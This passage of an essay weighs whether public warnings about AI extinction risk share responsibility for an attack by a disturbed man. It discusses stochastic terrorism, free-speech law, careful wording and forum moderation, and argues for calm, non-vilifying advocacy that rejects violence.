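Alioto's best argument was that advocates are inconsistent. They follow a long chain of reasoning from present-day AI to the end of the world, he said, but struggle to follow a much shorter one from talk of airstrikes and universal death to someone getting hurt. People who claim to predict the behaviour of machines that don't exist yet should at least try to predict how an audience will behave. Yudkowsky tried to predict his readers' reactions in "Death with Dignity", and decided to speak plainly anyway.

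Some writers use the term "stochastic terrorism" for public language, usually vilifying a person or group, that makes an attack by someone in the audience likely, although nobody can predict who will carry it out. Suppose 10 million people hear a message that raises each listener's chance of committing an attack by 1 in 5 million. The message would cause two attacks on average, yet the speaker could meet thousands of listeners without noticing any effect.

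These figures are invented. Nobody knows the real ones for warnings about AI, and one case isn't enough to estimate them. Mowshowitz points out that the movement's rhetoric may have influenced the suspect, or that the suspect may have sought out PauseAI's server because he already thought that way. The suspect's illness doesn't settle whether the rhetoric contributed, because a man in a psychotic crisis can take the subject of his fears from what he reads, but he might have become just as frightened of something else if he had read different things.

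The warnings still plausibly add some risk. If someone believes a few executives are about to kill everyone he knows, he has a motive for violence he wouldn't otherwise have, and the warnings suggest a target. Even a tiny effect on each listener could matter in an audience of millions.

But the same is true of any warning about a grave danger that people can blame on someone. Climate campaigners say that oil companies are endangering billions of people, and opponents of abortion say that clinics kill children. A few listeners have attacked clinics and murdered doctors. If a small increase in the risk of violence made a warning wrong, hardly anyone could speak publicly about a large danger, even a real one. American law takes a much narrower view of speakers' responsibility. Since 1969 the Supreme Court has protected even open advocacy of violence unless the speaker is trying to provoke immediate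 lawless action and is likely to succeed.

Altman had given the warning too. In 2023 he and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In his post after the attack, he wrote that people's fear of AI was valid. If saying that AI might cause human extinction makes a speaker partly responsible for what a listener does, the heads of these AI companies share that responsibility.

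A movement can also make violence less likely by giving frightened people something lawful to do, and other members may notice when someone is becoming dangerous. PauseAI argued that people with legitimate concerns are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful way to pursue them. PauseAI organises petitions, so it has an interest in making this argument, but scholars have long thought that people turn to political violence more readily when they see no legitimate way to get a grievance heard. This also suggests that despair is more dangerous than the warning that AI may kill everyone. Someone who hears that warning can still join a campaign for a treaty, but has less reason to if they are also told that no campaign could work.

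### What care should speakers take?

Defenders of AI-risk advocacy say that people should give a true warning even if the most unstable person in the audience might misuse it. This is a good argument for giving the warning, but it doesn't justify every wording. Suppose a calm article and a furious one are equally likely to persuade a legislator, but the furious one is twice as likely to provoke an attack. The importance of the subject is then no reason to publish the furious one. A writer who compares each article only with saying nothing will miss this, because almost any wording seems worth the risk when human survival is at stake.

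Mowshowitz applies this to his own side. He thinks nearly everyone who worries about extinction has handled the subject well, but a few have come close to crossing the line. He wants advocates to stop calling AI developers evil or murderers, even if they think the words are accurate. He also tells them not to say that AI companies brought an attack on themselves, or that violence is the inevitable result of nobody stopping them.

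Calling AI developers "murderers" is inaccurate even if everything Yudkowsky says about the danger is true. Murder requires an intention to kill or something close to it, and he thinks the developers are making a mistake that will kill them too. The word also makes individual people seem like the danger, and people can be found at home. An article about chips and training runs is less likely to have that effect.

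The last phrase on Mowshowitz's list is harder to judge, because PauseAI came fairly close to it when warning of a growing risk from people with no peaceful outlet. Such a warning can help if it persuades officials to listen to peaceful campaigners, but it can also sound like a threat, particularly in the week of an attack. The safest way to give it is to leave out the companies and tell frightened people where they can go.

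Careful wording can conflict with honesty. Alioto and Shapira discussed whether Yudkowsky should have written about a "strong deterrent" instead of airstrikes. That phrase would have offended fewer people and been harder to quote against him, but it would also have told readers less about what he was asking them to support. He could have kept the word "airstrike" and added, in the same paragraph, that only governments acting under a treaty should use force, never private individuals. That would have taken a sentence or two, and the addition would have appeared in many of the places that later quoted the line about airstrikes without context.

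Alioto also argued for restraint on practical grounds, saying that people stop listening to those who use violent language. He said nobody could take any of Unabomber Ted Kaczynski's opinions seriously because he had mailed bombs to people. He recommended following the example of Carl Sagan, the astronomer who campaigned against nuclear weapons, rather than the Weathermen. He recalled that the world had perhaps 60,000 to 80,000 nuclear weapons in the mid-1980s and has about 10,000 to 12,000 now.

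The comparison has limits. The Weathermen bombed the Capitol in 1971 over the war in Indochina, not over nuclear weapons, and warhead numbers fell mainly because the Cold War ended. Sagan also described the danger in frightening terms, warning that smoke from a nuclear war could darken and freeze much of the Earth. His example supports peaceful campaigning, but it doesn't show that campaigners should avoid talking about catastrophe.

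Organisations that host discussions have duties that writers don't, because they can see individual messages. When Moreno-Gama posted one ambiguous line in December, it was reasonable for PauseAI to warn him rather than report him. Suppose that moderators across many such groups see 2,000 equally vague messages a year, and that one of the senders will go on to attack somebody. If they reported every message, 1,999 of the reports would be about harmless people, and many frightened users would move to places with no moderators. The moderator might have done better to talk to Moreno-Gama privately as well, since a conversation takes little time and could reveal that someone is ill. He didn't begin seeing a psychiatrist until about two months later, so the moderator may have had no other sign that anything was wrong.

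What the movement's opponents say can also influence people. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, said around the time of the attack that an investor had called for violence against him. The accelerationists who taunted advocates for not being violent implied that anyone who really expected extinction would do more than write about it. According to Villalobos, the document that police found on Moreno-Gama made a similar argument, that its author had to set an example to prove he was sincere. Nothing shows that he had seen the taunts. But anyone who tells frightened people that only violence would prove their sincerity is giving them the same reason to attack, and can't claim to be passing on a necessary warning.
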